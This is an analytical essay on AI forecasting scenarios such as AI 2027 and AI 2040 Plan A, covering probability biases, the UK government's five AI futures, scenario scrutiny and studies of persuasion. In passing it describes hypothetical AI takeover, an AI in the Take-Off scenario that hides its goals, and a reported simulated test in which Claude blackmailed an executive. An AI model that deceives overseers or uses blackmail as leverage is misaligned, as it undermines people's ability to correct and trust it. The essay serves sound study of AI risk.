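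Most of the forecasters were professional analysts attending a congress in Istanbul, and many had used scenarios in their work. Adding an invasion of Poland to the scenario more than tripled their average probability estimate for a diplomatic break, although the extra condition should have lowered the estimate.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together. A forecaster who thinks the superpowers would probably break off relations after an invasion lets that judgment raise their estimate that both events will happen. A scenario encourages the same mistake at every step. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate was similarly higher for a narrow question about extinction than for a broader question that included the same outcome.

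Psychologists still dispute what the Linda experiment shows. Some people may take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she isn't a feminist. To test this, Tversky and Kahneman asked another group to rate how probable each statement was on a nine-point scale, where that reading makes less sense, and 82% still rated the feminist bank teller higher. Gerd Gigerenzer, a prominent critic, has argued that "probable" can also mean "plausible" in ordinary English, which would make the common answer reasonable. When Tversky and Kahneman avoided the word and asked which statement people would bet on to win $10, 56% still chose the feminist bank teller. The wording therefore seems to explain some of the error but not all.

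Asking for a count instead of a percentage helped much more. In another experiment, 65% of students estimated that a higher percentage of men were over 55 and had had a heart attack than had had a heart attack at all. When the researchers asked how many men out of 100 fitted each description, 25% made the error. The figure fell to 11% among students who also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. The researchers acknowledge designing their problems to produce errors, so these figures don't show how often people make them in everyday life.

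### Imagining an event and listing its causes

In 1982 Kahneman and Tversky described the simulation heuristic, people's habit of judging how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine it happening. Reading how an AI might copy itself out of a company's data center makes that event easier to imagine, even if the account gives no evidence that it would happen.

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether imagining an event makes people think it is more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated his chances higher than those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined either a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that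 the team would play in a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better season record. Some students also had to explain the event they had imagined, but this made no further difference.

*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review by Derek Koehler, found the same pattern across many experiments. Koehler argues that people temporarily treat a possibility as true in order to imagine or explain it. This changes how they see the problem, and they then weigh evidence and look for more in ways that favour that possibility over the alternatives.

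If Koehler is right, a scenario's writers are at greater risk than its readers of overestimating its likelihood, because they spend months treating it as true. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* by assuming that each year had gone as described before writing the next. The AI Futures Project concedes in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* that writing a scenario in painstaking detail might have this effect on the writer.

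Trying to imagine something can also make it seem less likely. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Some were given symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles. Others had to picture an inflamed liver and a vague sense of disorientation, and they thought they were less likely to catch the disease than students who had only read about it. Someone who tries to picture AI ending humanity and can't may likewise mistake that failure for evidence that it won't happen.

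Listing the specific ways an outcome could happen also raises people's estimates of its probability, and breaking the alternatives into specific cases lowers them. *Support Theory* (1994), by Tversky and Koehler, calls this unpacking and proposes that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves.

In one of their studies, students put the chance that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause at 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their estimates added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the single estimate was 32%, while the separate estimates for accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes added up to 53%. More than 90% of American deaths at the time had natural causes, so judging the causes separately made the estimate for natural deaths more accurate and the one for unnatural deaths much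 less accurate.

In 2004 Steven Sloman and colleagues complicated the theory by finding that unpacking an outcome into atypical cases could lower its judged probability. Students thought death from disease was less likely when asked about pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis "or any other disease" than when asked only about "disease". A campaigner who illustrates AI risk only with exotic examples might therefore make the risk seem less likely.

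Participants in a debate about AI can raise estimates of the risk by listing ten ways that AI could kill everyone, or lower them by listing ten ways that people could notice and stop a dangerous system. Someone who has read only one of the lists should expect their estimate to be biased.

### Many unlikely paths to one outcome

An outcome can be fairly likely even if each path to it is very unlikely. Suppose there are twenty ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, each with a probability of 1%, and no two can happen together. The chance of a catastrophe is then 20 × 1%, or 20%. A critic could correctly say of each of the twenty that it will almost certainly not happen. Ruling one out would only lower the total to about 19%.

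If the paths were independent and more than one could happen, the total would be slightly lower, at 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reason this way in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They don't expect the events of their story about an AI called Sable to happen. Their reasoning is a good answer to anyone who rejects their conclusion because the story's cancer virus seems far-fetched, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is likely. Nobody has a complete list of the paths to extinction, let alone their probabilities, and humanity survives on many other paths.

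The paths may also share a step. If all twenty catastrophes require superintelligence, their combined probability can't exceed the probability of superintelligence. Suppose the 1% figures assume a 50% chance that anyone builds it, and the true chance is 10%. Each path then has a probability of 0.2%, and the total falls from 20% to 4%. Evidence about a shared step can therefore change the total far more than an argument about whether one path is plausible.

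Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge probabilities by imagining scenarios tend to overrate outcomes that need a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan. They underrate the plan's failure, which can be just as probable, because it could happen in many unlikely ways. This bias can also make people too confident about safety. If a plan for controlling AI needs ten safeguards to work, and each has a 90% chance of working given that the earlier ones have worked, the plan has about a 65% chance of failing. If psychological biases make the race ending of *AI 2027* too convincing to readers, the same biases may also make its hopeful ending too convincing.

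The result of the flood experiment could therefore mean either that the students who read about an earthquake gave too high an estimate, or that those who read only about a flood gave too low an estimate because they hadn't thought of earthquakes. The two averages are inconsistent under the rule, but we can't tell from the rule which one to change.

Detail improves a person's estimate when it points out a cause or an obstacle they had overlooked and they adjust the overall probability. If *AI 2027* is the first plausible account of a takeover that a reader has seen, it may be reasonable for them to consider a takeover more likely. But detail can also lead people to judge the path they can picture as more likely than the outcome it leads to. A reader who gives a 20% chance to a takeover in 2027 by one company's research AI, but only a 10% chance to a takeover by any AI at any time, has made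 the same mistake as the forecasters in Istanbul.

### Is *AI 2027* too smooth?

Max Harms works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky and Soares lead. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Harms calls the AI 2027 scenario "unrealistically smooth". Its authors repeatedly asked what would most plausibly happen next, and Harms compares the result to the planning fallacy, people's tendency to plan a project as if nothing will go wrong. Real life includes wars, terrorist attacks, tariffs on computer chips and chief executives who turn out to be criminals. Some surprises, such as a breakthrough in hardware, would speed AI up, but Harms thinks others could slow it down by much more.

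A story can be unlikely overall even if its author chooses the most plausible event at each step. Suppose, for illustration, that each month has a 5% chance of an event large enough to delay the story. Any given month will most likely be calm, so a careful author writes 33 calm months from April 2025 to December 2027. The chance that all 33 are calm is 0.95³³, or about 18%.

A surprise, such as a blockade of Taiwan in March 2027, would have made *AI 2027* more like real history but less probable, since that particular blockade will almost certainly not happen. A story without surprises can be likelier than any other single story and still move much faster than events probably will. Harms therefore predicted that people would look back on *AI 2027* and think it too fast. So far they have some reason to, since by late 2026 AI had progressed somewhat more slowly than in the story.

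Harms raises this objection but still takes the danger seriously. In the timeline Harms considers most likely, humans lose control of the planet mostly in 2028. Harms considers only the race ending realistic and writes that the slowdown ending "contains a lot of wildly optimistic miracles".

People who worked on the scenario accepted much of this. In the comments on *Thoughts on AI 2027*, one of them wrote that the progress in the scenario was close to their most likely timeline, but their median for AGI was the second half of 2028. Kokotajlo conceded that the race between AI companies was closer than he had realised when he gave OpenBrain a lead of several months. He still thought one company might get a couple of months ahead within a few years.

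A commenter complained that a timetable prepares people only for events that happen exactly on time. Harms replied that *AI 2027* is a forecast, not a plan, and that a good plan should work in many different futures.

### Is it persuasive fiction?

A review in Inference Magazine recommends reading *AI 2027* both as a forecast and as speculative fiction that tries to convert readers to its authors' beliefs. The reviewer agrees that AI will progress very quickly, but calls the story "a backwards rationalisation for how a singularity could happen". (The singularity is a point at which AI improves so fast that nobody can foresee what follows.)

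The team can partly answer this charge, because it reached the race ending by writing forward from the present. But this method can't remove a belief the team started with. People who already expect fast progress will find it the most plausible next step at every stage, and Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was 2027 before the team began its first draft.

The reviewer also objects that a story hides how uncertain its authors are. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, estimated how long AI would take to gain each of the abilities it still needed to outperform the best human coders. His 80% range was two weeks to 18 months for one ability, and one month to four years for making such an AI fast and cheap enough. These ranges appear in the research published with the scenario, but in the story the finished coder arrives in March 2027. Inference Magazine's reviewer thinks it could come anytime from 2027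 to 2035.

The AI Futures Project admits that this is a weakness of scenarios. A story has to follow one path, and it would be awkward to write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI". A story also doesn't show which details matter to its conclusion, so critics can waste time on minor ones. The group used footnotes, expandable boxes and separate research papers to make up for this, but someone who reads only the story still sees a single date.

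Critics can also misuse the conjunction rule. *AI 2027* contains hundreds of details, so the probability that all of them come true is practically zero, but the same is true of an equally detailed story in which AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Even what actually happens would have looked extremely improbable if someone had described it in full beforehand. It is more useful to estimate the probability of the few claims that a story's conclusion depends on.

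### Remedies

Writing several scenarios is the usual remedy, meant to reduce overconfidence, which is a large problem in forecasting. According to *Unpacking the Future*, when people give a range that they are 90% sure contains a future value, the range usually contains it only 50% to 60% of the time. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, suggests that scenarios use one bias to counter another. A detailed story makes an extreme future seem likelier than it should, which leads people to widen a range that was too narrow.

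Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether this works. As Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) explain in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Schoemaker's business students gave wider ranges for figures such as profit margins after using scenarios, but the study had no control group. In a 1996 study by Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek that did have one, psychology students forecast things such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago, and those who used one or more scenarios became more confident.

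Phadnis and colleagues studied experts who were advising US transport agencies on investments for the next 30 years. At one port, the experts changed 69.5% of their judgements after working with several scenarios, but their average confidence only rose from 0.811 to 0.814. They came to favour investments that had done well in the scenario they used and to oppose those that had done badly. After seeing several scenarios, they also preferred more flexible investments, which is probably wise over 30 years. This study had no control group either, so the workshop discussions may have caused some of the changes.

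Adding scenarios can even make forecasts worse. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) gave 68 business students graphs of past demand for phones and tablets and asked them to forecast the next week's demand. The correct forecast was always 125 units, and students who saw only the graphs missed it by about 17 units on average. Those who also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario missed it by 23 or 24, and were just as overconfident.

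The students seem to have believed whichever scenario matched the latest change in demand and discounted the other. People who read both a frightening and a hopeful AI scenario could do something similar, believing the first after a week of bad news and the second after a quiet month.

How people use the scenarios probably matters more than how many they have. In an experiment that Derbyshire (2025) describes in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, people chose more extreme values when asked for "surprising" outcomes than when asked for "plausible" ones. "Plausible" produced about the same values as "probable". An author who asks only for the most plausible next step would therefore probably leave out the kind of disruption that Harms had in mind. But having several explanations can make people feel they no longer need more data, according to *Sequential and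 simultaneous multiple explanation*.

Better evidence supports changing the question. Tversky and Kahneman greatly reduced errors by asking for a number of people out of 100, so scenario writers could ask in how many of 100 possible futures an event happens. Harms similarly urged Kokotajlo to compile statistics on the outcomes of the tabletop games he had played before writing the scenario. These counts would show how much the outcomes vary, but they wouldn't give real probabilities, because how each game ends depends partly on the players' assumptions about AI.

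Authors could also state which steps their conclusion depends on and give a probability for each. Suppose an author thinks there is a 50% chance that AI takes over AI research by 2030, a 40% chance that superintelligence then follows within a year, and a 40% chance that it is misaligned and nobody finds out in time. The probability of this kind of takeover is then 8% (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4), not counting other paths to the same outcome. A critic who thinks the first figure should be 10% can calculate that the total falls to 1.6%, without arguing about details the conclusion doesn't depend on, such as whether a committee would vote 6–4.

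## How are scenarios used to test policies?

A government can use a scenario to test a policy without deciding how likely the scenario is. Officials suppose the scenario has come true, ask whether the policy would still work, and change the policy if it wouldn't. British officials do this with five futures for AI. The AI Futures Project prefers to write a single detailed future in which the policy succeeds. Both methods expose weaknesses in plans, but there is little evidence on whether they lead to better decisions.

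### From nuclear war to oil prices

In the 1950s Herman Kahn worked as a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so planners had no experience to draw on. Kahn worked through how such a war might start and what the survivors would face, and called these accounts scenarios, a word from film-making. In his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, he estimated that the US economy would recover in one year if two million people died and in 100 years if 160 million did. The figures were largely guesswork, but Kahn wanted readers to see that some nuclear wars would be far worse than others, and that planning was therefore worthwhile.

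Pierre Wack made the method famous in business while working at the oil company Shell. In 1972 he and his colleagues warned Shell's managers that the era of cheap and steady oil might soon end. They reasoned that countries such as Saudi Arabia would earn more than they could usefully spend, so they would have little reason to pump as much oil as the world wanted. In October 1973 war broke out in the Middle East, Arab producers cut supplies, and within months the price of oil roughly quadrupled. In the usual telling, Shell reacted faster than its rivals because its managers had already imagined the shock, and the company rose from one of the weakest big oil companies to one of the strongest.

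Much of that story comes from Wack and other Shell planners, and people who have studied the company disagree about how much the scenarios contributed. Wack admitted that the first presentations interested managers more than they changed what managers did. Shell also bought half of an American nuclear reactor business in 1973 and lost heavily on it. Its rivals differed in many other ways, such as where they got their oil, and there is no way to observe how Shell would have done without the scenarios.

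### The British government's five futures

The UK Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, works in the same tradition. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates scenarios that the office wrote in 2023 and published in April 2025.

For the original set, the office consulted more than 70 experts and looked for critical uncertainties, meaning factors that are both very important and very hard to predict. It chose five: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how countries deal with one another over it. It then drew an axis for each, running between two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030.

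Picking one end of each of the five axes gives 32 possible futures. The office compared every outcome with every other and threw out the combinations that made no sense together, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative, so these are not necessarily the five most likely futures.

In the June 2026 update, the office added job losses as a sixth uncertainty, because AI can spread widely without replacing many workers. It also scored each future from 1 to 5 on every axis. Four of the futures are revised from the 2023 set, and Augmented Growth is a new, more hopeful one.

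| Future | What has happened by 2030 | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress slows and AI disrupts less than people expected | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Progress slows, but cheap models that anyone can download spread widely, and so does misuse | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | AI can do most remote work, but people stay involved and the economy booms | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
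| Transformation Economy | AI can do most remote work and replaces many of the people who did it | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at nearly everything and hides its goals | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Some change occurs even at a score of 1. In Slow Burn, for example, AI writes nearly all computer code. The six five-point scales allow 15,625 combinations (5⁶), so a policy that works in all five futures has been tested against only a tiny sample. The futures are also not entirely independent of other people's stories. Take-Off closely resembles *AI 2027*, with a deceptive AI, a leaked memo and China close behind.

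The office gives no probabilities for its five scenarios. It argues that when people don't even know the range of possible outcomes, calculating probabilities won't remove the uncertainty. There is also a practical reason to leave them out, since officials who saw 45% beside one scenario might ignore the other four. But a department with a limited budget can't prepare equally for everything. If a policy fails only in Take-Off, it matters a lot whether that scenario has a 1% or a 30% chance, and without probabilities from the office, each department has to guess.

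The office expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI, so it presumably considers the Open Frontier scenario, in which many companies and countries compete, one of the less likely futures.

### One policy in two of the futures

The scenarios leave out any new British policy, so officials can add one and see what it changes. For example, they could test a government offer of a year of paid training in supervising AI systems for every office worker who loses a job to AI. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy make a good pair for this test because AI is equally capable in both.

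In Augmented Growth, the training mostly works. Employers keep people involved in most tasks, many new jobs appear in installing and overseeing AI, and economic growth can fund the training. But officials would still find that many workers depend on AI so completely that they struggle when it fails, so the training should also teach them to do the work without it.

In Transformation Economy, the same offer largely fails. From 2029, firms suddenly automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. People override AI less and less, so the work that trainees are preparing for is disappearing. The remaining vacancies are in jobs that need manual skill or human contact, such as care and construction. Training can help people compete for these jobs, but it creates few new ones. Meanwhile, income tax revenue falls and welfare spending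 rises, so the government has less money for training when the most people apply for it.

Officials could respond now by letting people use the training offer for courses in care work or construction, and by deciding how to support those who find no work. They could also watch entry-level hiring, which collapses in many sectors in the Transformation Economy scenario. A sharp fall in this hiring across many professions would be a reason to move money from courses to income support.

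The results depend on which scenarios officials choose. The Government Office for Science describes a case study in which the health department assumed AI would be highly capable and used only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. This made the work more manageable, but the department did not test what would happen if it reorganised care around AI that then stopped improving.

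### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project thinks many AI policy proposals are too vague to stress-test. In 2025 it recommended scenario scrutiny, which means trying to write a plausible, detailed scenario in which a proposed policy makes the world better. At each step the writer asks what happens next, and whether every actor is already doing what best serves its own interests. The table lists the weaknesses the project hopes this will expose.

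| Weakness | Example |
|---|---|
| Fine words without content | A call for many democracies to develop AGI together that doesn't explain how |
| A bad analogy | Retraining schemes copied from earlier waves of automation, although AGI could do the new jobs too |
| Consequences that nobody has thought through | "Beat China in an AGI race" |
| Actors who ignore their incentives | A safety treaty that no country tries to escape |
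| Parts that contradict each other | A pause that begins before anyone can verify it |
| Missing the main problem | A law making developers liable for harm, when the danger is a race to build misaligned AI |

The race with China shows how the method works. The project quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who supposes that the US gets AGI first and shows it off. China's leader, Xi Jinping, realises his mistake, declares a national emergency and is on course to have AGI a year later. For that year, only the US has millions of AGIs, and Gwern asks what it would do with them. It could sabotage China's AI programme by hacking, or ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes. It could also sell China a licence, or do nothing, in which case the US would have a year of economic growth above 10% before China caught up.

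Hacking and air strikes risk a war, granting a licence gives away the lead, and waiting lets the lead run out. A government that wants to win the race has to choose among these options before it knows how valuable winning would be. It can promise to win the race without making that choice, but someone writing a scenario has to make it before the story can continue.

The other example comes from the project's own drafting. The team wanted the US and China to agree on a pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. Each country would need to check that the other had stopped, but much of the technology for doing so didn't exist. So the team added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, modelled on Operation Warp Speed, which accelerated COVID-19 vaccines in the US. This also changed what they wanted governments to do first in the real world.

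How well a policy does under scrutiny depends on which scenario the writer finds plausible. A liability law achieves little against the race in *AI 2027*, but it could help a good deal in Slow Burn, where AI agents delete people's documents and criminals hijack them. The project accepts this and suggests that supporters of a modest policy write a scenario in which the policy matters, then ask how contrived the story had to be.

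The project also acknowledges that the method has drawbacks. A busy minister can read a list of principles in a minute, but not a long story. Writers may grow more confident while skipping over the parts that still confuse them. Perhaps the biggest risk is planning too closely around one scenario, so the project recommends policies that would also work in many other futures. Scrutiny therefore works better alongside contrasting scenarios than in place of them. In a comment, one reader rejected the assumption that leaders follow their country's interests at all, citing Donald Trump's tariffs.

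### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project on 9 July 2026, applies scenario scrutiny to the group's own recommendation that the US and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) goes through the story year by year. In 2029 the US president proposes the deal and China accepts. Owners of large data centers and their suppliers declare their large chip purchases and sales, and each country sends inspectors to the other. By the end of the year, each country is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power. All new training stops while engineers fit devices that can verify the pause.

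In this scenario, research restarts in 2030 under four principles. Governments slow progress whenever safety requires it, companies publish nearly all their research, dozens of firms in many countries catch up with the leaders, and everyone favours progress that they could reverse by switching off a data center. In 2035, when AI matches the top human experts in every field, governments stop it from becoming more capable and spend the next few years on alignment. By 2040 they trust AI enough to let careful development of superintelligence resume.

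To discourage cheating, each country builds its new data centers where its rival could easily reach them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, both countries could lose those data centers. The scenario's term for this is "mutually assured compute destruction".

They also sketch other plans. The table gives estimates that Hamamoto reports for what would happen if the US attempted each plan from early 2029. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, estimated the chances of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI, but has little confidence in the exact figures. The last column shows the range across five authors.

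| Plan | Chance of avoiding a takeover | Chance that the plan is what happens |
|---|---|---|
| A: slow down under a verified international deal | 72% | 3% to 15% |
| B: sabotage China's AI, including by physical attack, and use the lead for safety | 50% | 8% to 15% (including sabotage without physical attacks) |
| C+: slow down through American regulation | 45% | 8% to 25% |
| C: the leading company gives up some of its lead for safety | 40% | 10% to 20% |
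| D: race at nearly full speed | 25% | 25% to 50% |

The authors thus recommend a plan that they consider unlikely, and Lifland estimates that it would still leave more than a one-in-four chance of a takeover. This is consistent, since a plan can be worth recommending even if nobody adopts it. The comparison doesn't include an indefinite halt, which they call Plan S. They think it might be even better than Plan A but expect such a deal to break down eventually.

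Plan A combines a recommendation with a forecast. The AI Futures Project recommends carrying out the plan and predicts the effects that would follow. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, says that America makes only good choices in the scenario because the authors decided it would, while other countries follow their own interests and try to thwart America when that benefits them. The American offer is therefore an assumption, and China's acceptance is a forecast that could prove wrong.

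Scenario scrutiny is supposed to catch actors who ignore their incentives, but the United States was exempted from this test, even though American companies and politicians would have strong incentives to reject Plan A.

### What critics said about Plan A

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that inspecting chips can't settle whether the US or China should be ahead. China would like the US-China deal because it would get access to American algorithms and time to catch up, but those concessions are the ones most likely to make the US refuse. China would see a deal that kept the US far ahead as containment.

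*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers part of this. The team expects China to agree because China is losing the race and will like its position less as AI improves. This is a much better explanation of why China would agree than of why the United States would.

Krier, who has worked for the British government, objected to the format itself. He argued that such stories lock in their assumptions, that detail makes them seem more coherent than they are, and that they blur the line between what their authors expect and what they want. The team replied that coherence is hard to fake, because they often had to drop ideas that contradicted another part of the plan while drafting. They conceded that they wished they had done better at separating their expectations from their preferences.

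Readers can mistake what happens in a scenario for what its authors recommend. In Plan A's story, the handover to AI happens in 2040. According to Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the plan's authors would want a slower handover, as did Richard Ngo, who criticised drafts of the plan. Someone who read only the story would reasonably take 2040 as the authors' advice.

Other critics doubted particular predictions. Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis saw no realistic path to the story's economic growth of about 50% in a single year and thought it close to "science fantasy". Zvi quotes Kyle Corbitt, who can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centers in their country, especially if China chose Canada because it was an easy target for the US.

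Under the proposal in *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), countries keep adding computing power that the rules stop them from using to build better AI. Larsen explains that Tom Davidson worries this would create "dry tinder", because if the rules collapsed, everyone could race with far more machines than before. In response, Larsen suggests a version that limits the machines themselves, which he thinks would also be easier to enforce.

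Some people reject the premise. Zvi quotes the journalist Timothy Lee, who found the scenario so implausible that he didn't know where to start. Lee doesn't believe superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful, and a story that assumes great danger can't show what the plan's downsides would be if he is right.

The British scenarios can help test the timing of a deal like Plan A's. In Slow Burn, AI progress slows after 2028, so a deal in 2029 would make companies publish valuable secrets and let foreign inspectors into data centers to guard against a danger that wasn't close. In Take-Off, AI passes human experts from 2029 and already controls critical systems, so the same deal might come too late. Plan A works best if AI is not yet dangerous in 2029 but soon will be. A government unsure when AI will become dangerous could start with the parts that are useful in most futures, such as better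 ways to verify what a data center is doing.

The authors have since moved somewhat in this direction. Hamamoto reports that in August 2026 they wrote that it might be good to start with American regulation and expand it into an international deal later. Larsen had listed that option the day after Plan A came out and linked it to Ngo's criticism. Larsen also wants people to write rival plans as detailed scenarios, because only Plan A has been written that way. Until they do, Plan A's faults will be easier to see than its rivals' because it is more detailed.

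### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, each participant plays a role, such as a president, an AI company or the AI itself, and decides what that actor does next. Someone playing China can refuse a deal that an author working alone could have China accept to suit the plot. The AI Futures Project used such exercises again for Plan A, and values them because players tend to follow the incentives of their roles.

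Some experimental evidence supports this. In 2002 the forecasting researcher Kesten Green published a test in which people predicted the outcomes of six real conflicts by choosing from short lists of options. People who simply thought about each conflict were right 28% of the time, about as often as guessing would be. Game theorists were right 37% of the time. Groups who acted out the conflicts reached the real outcome 64% of the time.

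The advantage is large, but it was found in ordinary disputes, such as arguments over pay, between people whose aims could be described in a short briefing. A player can represent a union leader fairly well, but nobody knows how to play a superintelligent AI. A game that includes one may be more useful for learning how presidents and companies would behave under pressure than for learning how the AI would behave.

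### Does any of this improve decisions?

An exercise can reveal a problem but lead to little change. In October 2016, British officials rehearsed a flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country wasn't ready for a severe one. Much of the work they recommended was still undone when COVID-19 arrived in 2020. They had also rehearsed for flu, whereas COVID-19 was caused by a coronavirus with different characteristics.

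Research on companies is also inconclusive. In 2001 Richard Phelps and colleagues compared British firms that used scenario planning with firms that didn't. They found signs of better financial results among IT consultancies, but the results for water companies were less clear. Well-run firms may also be more likely to try scenario planning, which could explain any better results. The transport experts studied by Phadnis and colleagues came to prefer flexible investments, but no one has shown that those investments turned out better.

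There is even less evidence for AI policy. The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used its scenarios and regularly ask for them. Its health case study describes the interviews and analysis in detail but identifies no decision that changed as a result. The clearest change was at the AI Futures Project, where writing a scenario led the team to give verification technology a higher priority. That was probably an improvement, because a deal that nobody can check is unlikely to last. But the project was judging its own work, and a careful reader of the original proposal might have spotted the gap without a scenario.

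A government could run a fairer test cheaply by giving scenarios to a randomly chosen half of the teams drafting AI policies. Reviewers who don't know which teams had the scenarios would then look for faults in the finished drafts. This would measure the quality of the plans but not their results. To measure results, departments would have to record which decisions they changed because of a scenario and what they would have done otherwise, so that someone could compare the two with events in 2030.

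## Do specific scenarios change what people believe and argue about?

Specific scenarios attract readers and give experts particular steps to argue about. There is much less evidence that they change public beliefs, because most experiments have tested arguments or very short stories. It is also hard to find a policy that exists because of a scenario. *AI 2027* is the most useful case, since it had a large audience for a forecast and its authors kept a record of the replies.

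### Stories, warnings and a book talk

For an honours thesis, Tabi Ward led the experiment that came closest to testing scenarios. Ward's team gave each of 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia one short story about an AI harm, such as biased facial recognition, a deepfake, a harmful chatbot or a chemical weapon designed with AI. Each harm had two versions, one that followed a single victim and one that used statistics to describe the size of the problem.

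People became more concerned about AI after reading any of the stories, but the stories about a single victim had a significantly larger effect. Based on their analysis, the team attributed the difference to readers finding those stories more vivid. The most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent designed with AI, was also the only one about a hypothetical future, so a story can worry people about a harm that hasn't happened yet.

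These still differed from the scenarios Daniel Kokotajlo writes, because each covered one harm to one person, with no chain of events leading to a catastrophe. The victim made them vivid, whereas *AI 2027* is mostly about companies, computing power and committees. Ward's team measured concern just after people finished reading, so the worry may have faded by the next day.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, as something that "thinks" or "decides", changes readers' views of it. The wording made little or no difference. To check that one reading session could change people's views, the researchers also gave some participants a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and a report on simulated tests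 in which the AI model Claude blackmailed an executive.

The table shows how average answers changed among the 97 Doomsday readers in the analysis and among readers of the four other packets, which gave neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems. All three questions used five-point scales.

| What people read | Positive view of AI's effect on society | Faith in safety testing | Concern about losing control of AI |
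|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday packet | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 |
| Neutral packets (range across four) | +0.05 to +0.13 | +0.13 to +0.27 | −0.75 to −0.29 |

There is strong evidence for the first two changes among Doomsday readers. The result on losing control was inconclusive, which is surprising because much of the packet was about that. Average concern fell among Doomsday readers, but it fell further among people who had read neutral packets. The team asked different questions about losing control before and after the reading, and people may have found the later ones harder to agree with. If so, the Doomsday packet kept concern higher than it would otherwise have been. The team didn't test that difference between the groups, so this is only a plausible reading of the averages.

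The question about society was the same both times, so it is the most reliable of the three. A fall of 0.4 on a five-point scale is noticeable, but it is not a reversal of opinion. Because the packet combined arguments, a profile of a worried scientist and an account of a test, it is unclear which of them affected the answers. The result does suggest that content matters more than phrasing, at least in a single sitting.

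In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who filled in a survey both before and after the event.

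The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up only one range, from 50% to 70%. Most people (61%) didn't change their answer.

Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, but two people are far too few to establish that.

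The survey had no control group, and people who attend an evening talk about human extinction are not typical of the public. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Some attendees may also have given higher answers afterwards out of politeness, even though the survey was anonymous. Soares, the speaker, was one of the two people who reported the result. His talk summarised the book's case for danger, so the survey measured the effect of an argument and a debate, not of the book's story about Sable.

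### How far arguments move people, and for how long

The research group AI Impacts tested written arguments more directly in four polls of about 570 people in total, described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument for worrying about it, and then estimated the chance again.

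In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments. After reading them, 21 people lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 didn't change it. Many of those who lowered it still said they found the argument fairly compelling. In the main poll, which left out the counterarguments, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

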